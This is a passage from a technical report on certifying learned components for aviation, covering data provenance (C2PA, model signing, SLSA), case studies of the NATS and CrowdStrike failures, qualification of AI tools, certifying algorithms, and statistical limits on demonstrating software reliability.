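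For a network that chooses between classes, a small difference in scores can change the answer only when the two highest scores are close. Suppose the network must classify at least 99 per cent of 10,000 images correctly and achieves 99.2 per cent in the framework. If no score changes by more than 0.001, the answer can change only where the two highest scores are within 0.002 of each other. If 12 of the correctly classified images are that close, the worst possible result is 99.08 per cent, which still passes.

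Engineers should check the formulas for other measures before relying on them. For mean squared error, Valot and colleagues' formula allows for a rise of *ε*² + 2*ε*|bias|, where *ε* is the largest difference and bias is the average signed error. Suppose a network is wrong by +1 metre on one image and −1 metre on another. Its bias is 0 and its mean squared error is 1. If the aircraft's computer shifts the answers by +0.1 and −0.1 metres, the mean squared error rises by 0.21 to 1.21, but the formula allows for a rise of only 0.01. Using the mean absolute error in place of the bias gives the correct limit.

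Valot and colleagues applied the method to several industrial networks and report that the converted networks can keep the required properties even when they use less precise numbers or run on an embedded computer. However, their definition of semantics preservation and their condition for an exact copy cover only the images in the test set. The original and converted networks could in principle differ by more on a new image.

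To cover every image, a team has to prove that the program and the description define the same function. The proof requires a format that defines each operation exactly, and it is feasible because a network may have millions of weights but only a few kinds of operation. Engineers can prove once that their code for a convolution, the sliding filter in the padding example, matches the format's definition for any weights and any input. They then check that the generated program connects the operations in the same order as the file.

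The general-purpose ONNX format leaves some of these details open, so an ONNX working group began writing a safety-related profile. The group aims to restrict the set of operations and define each one exactly, in some cases in a formal mathematical language. A profile can also remove options that make mistakes more likely, for example by banning automatic padding and requiring every file to specify its padding zeros explicitly.

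Reviewers must also be able to inspect the compiler. Faure-Gignoux and colleagues found that the usual compiler for their accelerator, TVM, applies so many transformations that engineers can hardly trace the network through it. They wrote a simpler one that saves its output after each step, so a reviewer can compare each output with the previous one. So far they have run a small image-classification network, LeNet-5, on simulators of the accelerator, and their results on larger networks are preliminary.

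A complete proof of this kind would be strong evidence that the converted network behaves like the trained one, as EASA and the draft standard both require. The converted network would also have the trained network's faults, so a perfect copy of the two-unit network would still give no warning at 12 metres left.

### What a C2PA manifest contains

The format of data does not show where the data came from. The best-developed standard for recording provenance comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The coalition designed it for shared photographs, video and documents, so that viewers can see whether a picture came from a camera or an AI system. A developer could also use it for training images.

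The record attached to a file is called a manifest, or Content Credential. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, uses the example of a photograph from a camera that supports the standard.

1. The camera writes assertions, which are statements about the picture, such as the model of camera. The standard defines about 20 kinds, and two are compulsory: a list of actions, such as "created", and a link to the picture itself.
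2. To make this link, the camera calculates a hash, a short number computed from the picture's bytes. Changing one pixel changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different picture with the same one.
3. The camera lists the assertions in a claim and signs it with a private key, a secret number. Anybody with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can produce it.
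4. The camera includes a certificate, in which a certification authority vouches that the key belongs to the named signer. Websites prove their identity in the same way.
5. A separate time-stamping authority can confirm when the manifest existed, so that the signature remains usable after the certificate expires.
6. The viewer's software recalculates the hash, checks the signature, and confirms that the certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's trust list and that nobody had revoked it.

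A valid manifest establishes that a recognised signer made the statements attached to a picture, and that nobody has changed the picture or the statements since. The manifest is still valid if the camera recorded the wrong airport.

If somebody edits the picture, the hash no longer matches. Editing software that supports the standard signs a new manifest and records the original as a "parent ingredient", so a viewer can trace the picture's history. Developers crop or shrink almost every image before they train a network on it. Unless their software signs a new manifest each time, an auditor can check the original photographs but not the images the network learned from.

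### What the conformance programme checks

All this depends on the signing product. An attacker who copies a camera's private key can sign any picture as if it came from that camera. In June 2025 C2PA therefore launched a conformance programme for certification authorities and for products that create or check manifests. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's developer guide, *C2PA conformance program*, the maker of a signing product must sign a legal agreement, submit evidence that the product writes correct manifests, and describe how the product generates and stores its keys and how it resists misconfiguration, abuse and attack.

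The programme has two assurance levels, which are unrelated to those of DO-178C. They indicate how confident a viewer can be that the statements a product signs reflect its intended behaviour. The higher level requires stronger controls, including hardware protection, according to *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, a guide from the certificate vendor SSL.com. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* reported that Google's Pixel 10 phone was the first device to reach the higher level. The certification authority records the level in each certificate. An individual phone can receive a lower level than its model allows, because the authority also considers the state of the phone's security when issuing the certificate.

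It is less clear how thoroughly anyone checks the makers' evidence. Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025) reports that participants in the first phase would assert their own compliance, because audits are complex and C2PA wanted to start quickly. C2PA (2025) states that the programme allows third-party testing, which is weaker than requiring it.

In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) conclude that a conventional offline camera cannot provide high-confidence provenance. They recommend secure enclaves, protected areas inside the device's hardware. A camera that collects training images in flight may well be offline too, so its signatures would deserve less trust unless it had a secure enclave.

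The programme's requirements cover manifests, keys and resistance to attack, but include no test of how accurately a product perceives the scene. A camera that uses a network to label runways could mislabel many of them and still sign every label at the higher level.

### Signed models, build records and bills of materials

Software developers have similar tools for program files, and some of these now cover neural networks. The simplest is model signing, in which the developer hashes every file in the trained network and signs the list of hashes. Before loading the network, the aircraft's maintenance computer recalculates the hashes and rejects the files if a single bit has changed. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool in April 2025. The signature shows that these are the files the developer signed, but not how the developer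 made them.

Build provenance, a signed record of the inputs, steps and computer platform that produced a file, fills part of that gap. The Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) framework grades such records. At build level 1, a record exists. At level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs it. At level 3, the service also isolates each build from others and keeps its signing key out of reach of developer-controlled steps, which makes the record much harder to forge.

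For a neural network, the training run is the build, and its inputs include the data set, the training program and the settings. A reviewer can often check an ordinary program's record by recompiling the source and comparing the results. This rarely works for a network, because small differences in the order of calculations usually lead to different weights. The reviewer therefore depends more on the record and has more reason to want level 3. Even at level 3, the record shows which data set was used but not whether the data was any good.

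An AI bill of materials lists what went into a system, such as data sets, ready-made networks and software libraries, along with their versions and licences. Two common formats for software bills of materials, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for this information. If a public collection of images turns out to have wrong labels, a manufacturer can search its bills of materials to find every product that used the collection. A format check can confirm that the developer filled in the required fields, but it can't reveal anything the developer left out of the list.

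### Lineage records in an audit

A bill of materials may list a data set of 100,000 images as one item. Lineage records also link each item to the items and steps that produced it. In the earlier example of a runway detector, the team added artificial haze to 2,000 clear images to fill a gap in its data. If 120 of those clear images were also in the test set, the network would train on hazy versions of test images, and its test score would be too high.

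An auditor who compared hashes would find no overlap, because the haze changed the pixels. Checking more than 100,000 images by eye would be slow and unreliable. Lineage records link every hazy image to its original, so one search finds all 120. The auditor could just as easily find every image that a careless annotator labelled, and every version of the network trained on those images. Such records make EASA's requirement for independent test data much easier to check.

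The European research project CERTAIN is trying to turn these records into evidence for certification. *Towards a Framework for Supporting the Ethical and Regulatory Certification of AI Systems* (Kovac, Neumaier and colleagues, 2025) describes its design. One component logs each stage of a system's development, and another tracks the origin of the data. The project also writes ontologies, formal vocabularies that connect items such as a data set or a test result to legal requirements, beginning with those of the EU's AI Act. A compliance engine then searches the records, checks whether they meet the certification criteria and produces a report.

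The plan covers automatic tests for qualities such as robustness and fairness as well as record-keeping. But in 2025 the project had only draft ontologies and early prototypes. Its 19 partners planned to try them in seven pilot projects in fields such as health, energy and finance, but none in aviation. Kovac and colleagues also acknowledge that matching technical records to legal requirements is hard. The AI Act, for example, requires training data to be sufficiently representative. A search can confirm that somebody recorded an assessment of this, but an expert still has to decide whether the assessment is right.

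### Whether anyone claims that certified data proves its source trustworthy

None of the organisations behind these schemes makes the much stronger claim that a system deserves trust because its data has a valid certificate of format or provenance. C2PA states that its credentials can show whether provenance data is well formed, free from tampering and signed by somebody on a trust list, but not whether it is "true". Young and colleagues add that trust in the content depends on how far a person trusts the signer. The Safety-Critical Systems Club notes that, strictly speaking, "data can neither cause nor prevent harm", so its guidance is to assess data within the system that uses it. IEEE's *Standard for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML) Terminology and Data Formats* covers only definitions and format requirements.

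The data supplier Jeppesen comes closest to making the strong claim. Its *certifications and letters of acceptance* advises airlines that they can assure the integrity of a navigation database by obtaining it from an accredited supplier. This assurance about the database depends on an authority having first examined the supplier. C2PA's programme likewise requires a product to conform before it receives a signing certificate. In both schemes, people trust the data because somebody has examined its source. Neither examination covers how well a learned component performs.

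## Whether trusted data can establish trust in the system that made it

A network's outputs are much easier to inspect than the network itself, so an authority that receives ten thousand outputs in the right format with valid signatures might feel more confident about the network that produced them. Whether that confidence is justified depends on what the format and signature checks establish. None of the organisations that certify data claims that a valid certificate makes the source trustworthy.

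### Four claims about a piece of data

Someone who trusts a file may believe that it is well formed, that nobody has altered it, that it came from the source it names, or that its contents are correct. Different evidence supports each claim.

| Claim | What supports it | How the data can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Format:** the file follows the agreed layout | A program that checks the file against the rules of the format | A clerk swapped the minutes and seconds in a runway's position |
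| **Integrity:** nobody has altered the data since its source signed it | A digital signature, as in a signed model or a C2PA manifest | The mistake was already there when the source signed |
| **Origin:** the data came from the named source | A certificate that links the signing key to the source, or a signed build record | The source is genuine but made a mistake |
| **Correctness:** the data is right | A new measurement, a comparison with a known answer, or a proof | |

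Suppose a surveyor measuring a runway's position misreads an instrument, enters the result in the correct format and signs the file. The file passes every check of format, integrity and origin, but the position is wrong. Correct data can also fail all these checks. A position that a pilot copies correctly onto a scrap of paper has no valid format, signature or certificate.

Acceptance under DO-200B, the standard for aeronautical databases, comes closest to being evidence of correctness, but only because the authority has examined the supplier. The airline learns nothing more about the quality of the supplier's work by checking the file again.

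### Ten thousand signed reports

A hypothetical detector reports the position of each vehicle it sees on a runway and signs every report. It is wrong 2 per cent of the time. Of 10,000 reports, all have the right format and a valid signature, and 200 are wrong. The detector signs right and wrong reports alike, so a valid signature does not help to tell them apart:

P(right | valid) = P(valid | right) × P(right) / P(valid) = 1 × 0.98 / 1 = 0.98

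The receiver was 98 per cent sure of each report before checking the signature and is exactly as sure afterwards.

Signatures are more useful if someone may tamper with the reports. Suppose an attacker changes the position in 500 of the 10,000 reports on their way to the control tower. If the tower accepts all of them, only 9,310 are right, or 93.1 per cent. If it discards the 500 with invalid signatures, 9,310 of the remaining 9,500 are right, or 98 per cent, which is the detector's own accuracy. Signatures can make the received data as reliable as the detector, but no more reliable.

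Signed reports also help investigators find the cause of errors. Suppose each report includes the version number of the network's weights, and 150 of the 200 wrong reports come from a version that produced a third of all reports. Then 4.5 per cent of that version's reports are wrong, compared with 0.75 per cent of the others. The maker can withdraw that version, and cannot blame the radio link for the errors. Investigators can make this comparison only after someone has found out which reports were wrong.

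A better argument for trusting the detector relies on its record. If inspectors compare 500 randomly chosen reports with the true positions and find 10 errors, the error rate is probably between 1 and 4 per cent. This is evidence about the detector itself. The signatures strengthen it by showing that nobody replaced the reports before the inspection, but everything the inspectors know about accuracy comes from comparing the reports with the true positions.

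The maker can also mislead inspectors by withholding reports. If it withholds 150 of the 200 wrong reports, the detector's error rate appears to be 0.5 per cent, and the signatures on the remaining 9,850 reports are still valid. If the detector numbered the reports consecutively before signing them, inspectors would notice the gaps.

### Weaknesses in the signatures

So far the example has assumed that the signatures work. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) examined this assumption for C2PA, in what they describe as the first comprehensive independent security analysis of the standard. C2PA's two security claims are that software for checking manifests can detect tampering with the credentials and that it can detect changes to the protected parts of a file. The researchers conclude that versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the specification achieve neither.

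| Weakness | What the team found |
|---|---|
| Software that checks manifests does not have to look for revoked certificates | One tool still accepted a signature after the camera maker had revoked the certificate |
| Some parts of a file may be unprotected | The team changed the location recorded in a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, and a checking tool displayed the false location |
| The signed data does not refer to the time stamp | The team replaced a time stamp, and tools displayed the new date without a warning |
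| Certificates expire | An image from a trial by the state of Arizona passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file |

C2PA made the revocation check optional to protect privacy, because the only method it permits is looking up individual certificates, which can reveal what a person is viewing. Golaszewski and colleagues point out that downloading the full list of revoked certificates would protect privacy better, but C2PA forbids it.

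Their verdict concerns what the specification guarantees against an attacker, and they accept that the cryptography is sound. A developer who collects training images could also set stricter rules than C2PA, for example by refusing files with unprotected parts and always checking for revocation. Version 2.3 adopted some of the team's suggestions, but version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their concerns. Engineers can therefore repair most of these weaknesses, but even a perfect signature would not correct the detector's 200 errors.

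A camera can also sign a picture it should not. On 27 August 2025, Nikon (2025) released firmware for its Z6III camera with a service intended to make photographs more credible by recording their provenance. The photographer Adam Horshack then used the camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon confirmed a fault on 4 September and suspended the service, according to an email quoted in PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reported that the company would revoke every certificate it had issued. Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation to November 2025. Months later, Adobe's checking tool still showed the AI image's signature as valid, while another tool showed it as invalid. Neither tool showed the revocation.

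Horshack had the camera itself sign the false image, so he did not have to forge its signature. Nikon could not withdraw trust from that image alone, and the revocation also covered certificates that photographers had used for genuine pictures.

### A valid manifest that contradicts the picture

Some AI companies add an invisible watermark to their images, a pattern in the pixels that a program can detect. An image can therefore contain two separate records of its origin, a watermark and a signed manifest. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether these records can contradict each other in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*. The team generated 500 images with an AI model, added a watermark to each, and made two signed versions of every image. The manifest in one version described the image as created by the AI model, and the manifest in the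 other described it as edited in a program called "PhotoEditor".

All 1,000 manifests passed the cryptographic check, and the watermark was still detectable in every image. The team also submitted one image to the public Content Credentials Verify website. The site identified the image as AI-generated when it carried the honest manifest, but showed it as edited by a person, with no mention of AI, when it carried the misleading one. The site reads only the manifest, not the watermark.

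Nemecek and colleagues attribute the deception to the omission of one field, which C2PA permits, but the misleading manifest also names a different action and a different program. They signed the images with their own research certificate, so the site warned that it did not recognise the issuer. They expect a recognised certificate to remove the warning but did not test this. Their expectation is plausible because, in the Nikon case, a commercial camera signed an AI image.

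As a remedy, the team proposes comparing the manifest with the watermark. This method correctly classified all 3,500 test images, including images that the team had compressed, cropped or processed to imitate a screenshot. The test was favorable to the method, because the team had added the watermarks itself and knew what to look for. If somebody removes the watermark, the comparison finds no contradiction and fails to detect the false manifest. Agreement between the two records is better evidence than one record alone, but both can still be wrong.

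### Two failures on accepted data

Conventional systems have also failed on data that had passed its checks. On 28 August 2023, the UK's air traffic control provider, NATS, received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The plan listed waypoints, named positions along the route. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, had converted the plan to a standard European format and added more waypoints. NATS's software had to extract the part of the route in UK airspace, so it looked for the waypoint where the flight would leave that airspace. It accepted a waypoint only if its name also appeared in the airline's original plan.

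| Possible exit point | In the original plan? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SITET | No, Eurocontrol had added it | Rejected |
| ETRAT | No | Rejected |
| DVL (Deauville, France) | DVL was there, but it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota | Accepted |

The software now had a flight that left UK airspace before entering it, so it shut down to avoid sending false data to controllers. The backup ran the same software, received the same plan and shut down too, all within about 20 seconds. Staff then had to enter plans by hand, about 60 an hour instead of 800. The failure affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million, according to the UK CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024). NATS found no safety incidents as a result.

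The flight plan complied with international rules, came through the recognised channel and described the intended route correctly. The fault was in the software that received it. A NATS design guide described how to handle duplicate names, but the manufacturer missed this when writing the code. NATS adds that it had not turned every step in the guide into a formal requirement. If it had, a reviewer tracing requirements to code might have found the gap. The system processed more than 15 million plans before one triggered the fault.

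In the second case, the check itself used the wrong number. The security company CrowdStrike frequently sends data files that tell its program on customers' Windows computers which suspicious activity to look for. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the definition for one kind of file specified 21 input values, but the program supplied only 20. Earlier files accepted anything in the 21st position, so the program never had to read it. On 19 July 2024, a new file required a specific value there, and the program crashed the computer by trying to read past the end of its list.

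CrowdStrike's checking software had compared the file with the definition, which allowed 21 values. CrowdStrike said in a preliminary report that the update "passed validation despite containing problematic content data". It affected about 8.5 million computers, according to a Microsoft figure in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. Microsoft had certified the program, but only with the data files that existed at the time. The program also had no check to stop it reading past the end of the list, and CrowdStrike added one after the failure. DO-178C's rules for parameter data require tests of such cases.

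Nothing was wrong with the flight plan, so certifying it would not have prevented the NATS failure. A certificate for the CrowdStrike file would not have helped either if the inspector had used the same definition. Neither failure involved a learned component, but a neural network that receives or produces certified data could fail in the same ways.

### Check the output or qualify the tool

In aviation, if a tool automates or replaces a step that DO-178C requires, developers must either verify the tool's output or qualify the tool by showing that it is reliable. RTCA's DO-330, published in 2011, sets out how to qualify a tool. The tool qualification level, from TQL-1 (the strictest) to TQL-5, depends on the software's assurance level and on the harm the tool could do.

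| Software level | The tool could put an error into the software | The tool could miss an error, and its result also replaces other work | The tool could only miss an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A program that generates code from a model could introduce an error into the software. If nobody checks the code, qualifying the program for Level A takes roughly the same evidence as Level A software, including requirements, design, code reviews and MC/DC for the program itself. A program that measures test coverage can fail to detect an error but can't introduce one, so TQL-5 is enough. Its users document what they need it to do and test that it does so, but they don't need evidence of how its maker developed it. Qualification covers a stated use and version, so developers have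 to reconsider it when either changes.

Developers usually take the alternative approach with compilers. They verify the compiled program through requirements-based tests and, at Level A, the object-code check described earlier. They do not usually qualify the compiler itself, although it could easily introduce an error into the software.

In September 2026 EASA restated the rule for AI tools used by approved organisations. A tool may not need qualification if somebody verifies its outputs "fully and independently". If people rely on an output in safety-related work without such verification, they should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The rule has no exception for outputs that have a signature or a valid format. Checking the signature and format can help a reviewer confirm which file the tool produced, but the reviewer still has to check what is in it.

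### AI that writes code or tests

Under this rule, an AI system may write code for an aircraft if developers verify the code as strictly as they would a programmer's. They can ignore how the AI works, just as they ignore how a compiler works. But the AI then saves them only the time spent writing the code. If it produces 30,000 lines in an afternoon and a reviewer can check 150 lines an hour, the review takes 200 hours.

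To avoid the review, developers would have to qualify the AI system. For Level A software, they would need evidence about the language model comparable to the evidence required for the software itself, and the model has the same problems as a network in the aircraft. Even for Level D software, the AI system would have to be qualified to TQL-4. Each new version of the system would also need a new assessment.

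An AI system that writes only test cases can't put an error into the aircraft, but it can produce tests that miss one. TQL-5 requires only that the tool do what its users need, but that need is hard to state in a form they can test. For example, "Write tests that would find any mistake" is not a testable requirement. Developers will therefore usually find it easier to review each test and its expected result against the written requirement.

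The review is especially important if the same AI system writes both the code and the tests. For example, the system might misread the earlier requirement, that an output must switch on when altitude exceeds 2,500 feet, as "2,500 feet or more".

| Altitude | Required output | AI-written code | Result the AI-written test expects | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,499 feet | off | off | off | passes |
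| 2,500 feet | **off** | **on** | **on** | **passes** |
| 2,501 feet | on | on | on | passes |

All three tests pass, and they achieve full MC/DC. A common way to judge tests is to introduce deliberate errors into the code and count how many the tests detect. That method would be misleading here. Changing "2,500 feet or more" to "more than 2,500 feet" would correct the code, but the second test would then fail, and the change would count as a detected error. A person who compares the tests with the requirement would find the mistake. A second AI system might find it too, but both systems may misread an unclear sentence in the same way, much as two networks can miss the same runway sign.

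The program that trains a neural network is also a tool, and developers have to check its output by testing the finished network.

### Outputs with evidence that a small program can check

Some algorithms, called certifying algorithms, produce an answer together with a certificate, which is mathematical evidence that the answer is right. A short, separate program called a checker uses the certificate to confirm the answer. Engineers then have to trust the checker, but not the program that found the answer.

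Suppose a program finds the shortest taxi route from a gate to a runway. The airport has two junctions, A and B, and five two-way taxiways. The program proposes the route gate–A–B–runway, which is 400 + 200 + 500 = 1,100 metres long. To show that no route is shorter, it also gives each place a number: 0 for the gate, 400 for A, 600 for B and 1,100 for the runway. The checker confirms that the numbers at the two ends of each taxiway differ by no more than its length.

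| Taxiway | Length in metres | Difference between the numbers | Within the length? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate to A | 400 | 400 | yes |
| Gate to B | 700 | 600 | yes |
| A to B | 200 | 200 | yes |
| A to runway | 900 | 700 | yes |
| B to runway | 500 | 500 | yes |

The number assigned to each point is 0 at the gate and 1,100 at the runway. No taxiway raises the number by more than its length in metres, so every route from the gate to the runway must be at least 1,100 metres long. The proposed route is exactly that long, so no route is shorter.

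A wrong answer cannot pass the checker. Suppose the program claimed that the route gate–B–runway, at 1,200 metres, was the shortest. It would need numbers that rise by 1,200 from gate to runway, but along the 1,100-metre route they can rise by at most 1,100. The checker would therefore reject any numbers the program supplied, whether the program was an ordinary algorithm, a neural network or something written to deceive the airport.

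The checker needs only a few lines of code, so engineers could develop it under DO-178C to whatever level the hazard required. But it would still rely on the map. If the taxiway from A to B closed this morning and the map does not show the closure, the checker will approve a route that no aircraft can use.

Proof-carrying code applies the same idea to programs. George Necula and Peter Lee introduced it in 1996, using small programs that filter network traffic inside an operating system. The producer sends a program with a proof that it obeys a stated rule, such as never reading past the end of a list. The receiver's checker works out from the program what must be true for it to obey the rule, then confirms that the proof establishes this. The program doesn't need a signature, because if somebody changes it on the way, either the proof no longer fits and the checker rejects it, or the changed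 program still obeys the rule.

A check of this kind could have stopped the CrowdStrike file of July 2024. Suppose the rule was that a file may read a position in the list only if the program supplies at least that many values. The file read position 21 and the program supplied 20 values, so the producer could not have proved that the file followed the rule. But the checker has to get the number of values from the program that will run. If it had used the number in the faulty definition, 21, the proof would have succeeded and the computers would still have crashed.

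Both methods need an exact statement of what counts as correct. Engineers can write one for a shortest route, a memory limit, and some properties of small networks. For those network properties, verification programs may one day supply proofs that a simpler program can check. Engineers can't write an exact statement for "there is a vehicle on the runway", because that depends on the world outside the computer.

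A valid certificate also doesn't show whether the producer's next answer will be correct. If a route-finding program is wrong 2 per cent of the time, the checker will reject about 200 of its 10,000 answers, whereas the detector's 200 wrong reports all passed the signature check. The airport can use the accepted routes without trusting the program, but it needs another way to find a route when the checker rejects an answer.

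## How much testing can show

Developers who cannot prove that a network works can still run the system for a long time and count its failures. What they learn depends on how long they run it and how closely the test resembles actual use.

### The limit from a test without failures

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of *λ* per hour. The probability that it runs for *t* hours without failing is e^(−*λt*). If *λ* were 3/*t*, this probability would be e^(−3), or about 5 per cent, and a less reliable system would be even less likely to get through the test. After *t* hours without a failure, engineers can therefore state with 95 per cent confidence that

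*λ* ≤ 3/*t*

It takes 300,000 hours of testing to support a failure rate limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour, the rate that aviation rules allow for major failure conditions. Supporting a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the rate allowed for catastrophic conditions, takes 3 billion hours.

| Limit on failures per hour | Hours without a failure | One copy running continuously | 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | 30 hours |
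| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 3,400 years |

Test hours from several copies add up only if each copy receives different inputs. A hundred copies processing the same recording all behave the same way, so they provide no more evidence than one. If one failure occurs, the limit on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/*t*, and supporting a claim of 10⁻⁵ per hour takes 470,000 hours.

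### The arguments of 1993

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, looked for ways around these figures and found none. One method is to fix a program's bugs as they appear and extrapolate the fall in its failure rate. They tried this with data from an experimental program whose failure probability per input was 0.98 after one bug was removed and 0.0008 after six were. A flight control system that handles ten inputs a second needs a failure probability of at most about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input to keep the probability of failure in a ten-hour flight to 10⁻⁹. If the trend continued, the program would reach this level after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

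Another idea is to have separate teams write several versions of a program, measure each version's failure rate and multiply the rates. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independent versions would. They add that no feasible test can rule this out for very reliable software. Suppose each of two versions fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a hundred-year test still has more than a 90 per cent chance of showing no joint failure.

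In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) used Bayesian statistics to work out what an observer should believe after a successful test. The observer starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. If the observer initially considers every rate equally plausible, a system that has run for *t* hours without failure has a probability of *t*/(*t* + *s*) of surviving another *s* hours. After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has an even chance of surviving another 1,000 but only about 1 chance in 1,000 of surviving another million.

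An observer with a more favourable prior belief can reach a stronger conclusion, but most of the confidence then comes from that belief. In one example, an observer concludes after 1,000 hours without failure that the system has an even chance of surviving a million. That observer must have put the chance at about 46 per cent before the test began.

A developer could try to justify such a belief with results from earlier projects. If a method has succeeded in all *n* previous uses, and the observer started with no opinion about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is 92 per cent after ten successes. This would be useful support for a modest claim, but it leaves an 8 per cent chance that the new system falls short, even if it is similar to the old ones.

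Littlewood and Strigini did not think that a target of 10⁻⁹ was excessive. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10 per cent chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many systems that could fail. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they denied having set a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system. Butler and Finelli had calculated, for example, that a system with only one input a day would need about 1.3 years of testing to reach their target, if each test took a tenth of a second. A network that processes ten camera images a second would need far longer, because it receives inputs much more often.

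### Why DO-178C gives software no failure rate

DO-178A, an early edition of the aviation standard, sets no numerical requirements for software errors because the available methods "do not yield results in which confidence can be placed" (quoted by Littlewood and Strigini). According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the current edition offers no guidance on models that predict reliability from measurements made during development, for much the same reason. IEC 61508, by contrast, recommends probabilistic testing, and highly recommends it at SIL 4 for validating the safety of a system's software, but states that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

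Littlewood and Strigini objected that authorities require a very low failure probability and then, because nobody can demonstrate it, accept other evidence that is insufficient. Defenders of DO-178B, the edition before DO-178C, used the same arithmetic to support that standard. They argued that if nobody can measure a rate of 10⁻⁹, requiring developers to state one would encourage them to invent it. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) takes a position between these, arguing that engineers can quantify software reliability in some cases, though probably not in all, and that those who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

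In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that good development practice is mainly evidence that a program has no faults, and gives little evidence of how often a faulty one would fail. Relying on good practice to show that there are no faults can work for a short conventional program, but not for a vision network, which will certainly make some mistakes. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) makes the same point about the software in autonomous vehicles. The developers of a learned component therefore have to estimate how often it fails, even if DO-178C does not require this for other software.

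### Combining tests with earlier evidence

Developers usually know something about a system before they test it. They may have verified a simple runtime monitor by conventional methods, for example, or tested the network in simulation. A full Bayesian calculation requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and few engineers could justify them all. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference instead. Engineers state only what they can defend, and the calculation then uses the least favourable probabilities that fit their statement.

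Suppose engineers want to claim that a system fails less than 10⁻⁵ times per hour. Before the test, they are 90 per cent sure that it has met a stricter design goal of 10⁻⁶. If the test produces no failures, the least favourable assumption is a 90 per cent chance that the rate is exactly 10⁻⁶ and a 10 per cent chance that it is just above 10⁻⁵, because such a system is the hardest unacceptable one to expose. After *t* hours, the probability that the claim is true is at least

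0.9e^(−0.000001*t*) / [0.9e^(−0.000001*t*) + 0.1e^(−0.00001*t*)]

At 83,000 hours the terms are 0.828 and 0.044, so the result is 0.828/0.872, or 95 per cent. The 3/*t* rule would require 300,000 hours, but its confidence describes how often a bad system would pass, whereas the Bayesian figure is the probability that the claim is true.

| Prior confidence in the design goal | Hours without a failure for 95 per cent confidence |
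|---|---|
| 50% | 327,000 |
| 80% | 173,000 |
| 90% | 83,000 |
| 95% | 0 |

The last row shows how much depends on the prior evidence. An engineer who is already 95 per cent sure does not need the test, and an authority would have to examine the source of that confidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) reports that the method could make road testing feasible for developers who already have fairly high confidence. The method does not make testing to 10⁻⁹ feasible, because even with the same 90 per cent confidence in a goal of 10⁻¹⁰, the test would take 830 million hours, or about 95,000 years.

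A single failure would also undermine this conclusion. If the engineers assume that no such system can have a failure rate below 10⁻⁹, one failure in the 83,000 hours reduces the guaranteed confidence from 95 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. This is because the least favourable assumption is now that a system that met its goal would almost never fail, which makes the failure strong evidence that this system did not meet it. The engineers would need about a million hours in total, with no further failure, to get back to 95 per cent.

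Engineers need detailed records of a system's errors. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether a car should brake. A log may show that the monitor was wrong 4 times in 50,000 decisions without showing whether it braked unnecessarily or failed to brake. They found that engineers who use such a log can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be cautious. Sorting the errors is also difficult, because if the car brakes and nothing happens, someone has to work out what would have happened if it had not braked.

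### Testing in simulation

Computers can now run some of these enormous tests. If 100,000 simulators each run ten times faster than real time, they complete 3 billion hours in about four months. But Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that when simulation makes such long tests practical, doubt shifts to the test equipment and the program that decides whether each answer is right.

Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that the simulator leaves out some real condition, such as glare from a wet runway, that would make the system fail once in 100,000 hours of service. That possibility adds 0.01 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁷ per hour to the expected failure rate, a hundred times the target. Another 3 billion simulated hours would not reduce it, because the simulator would leave out the same condition. To reduce it, the developers would have to compare the simulator with real recordings, which are limited by how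 much they can fly or drive.

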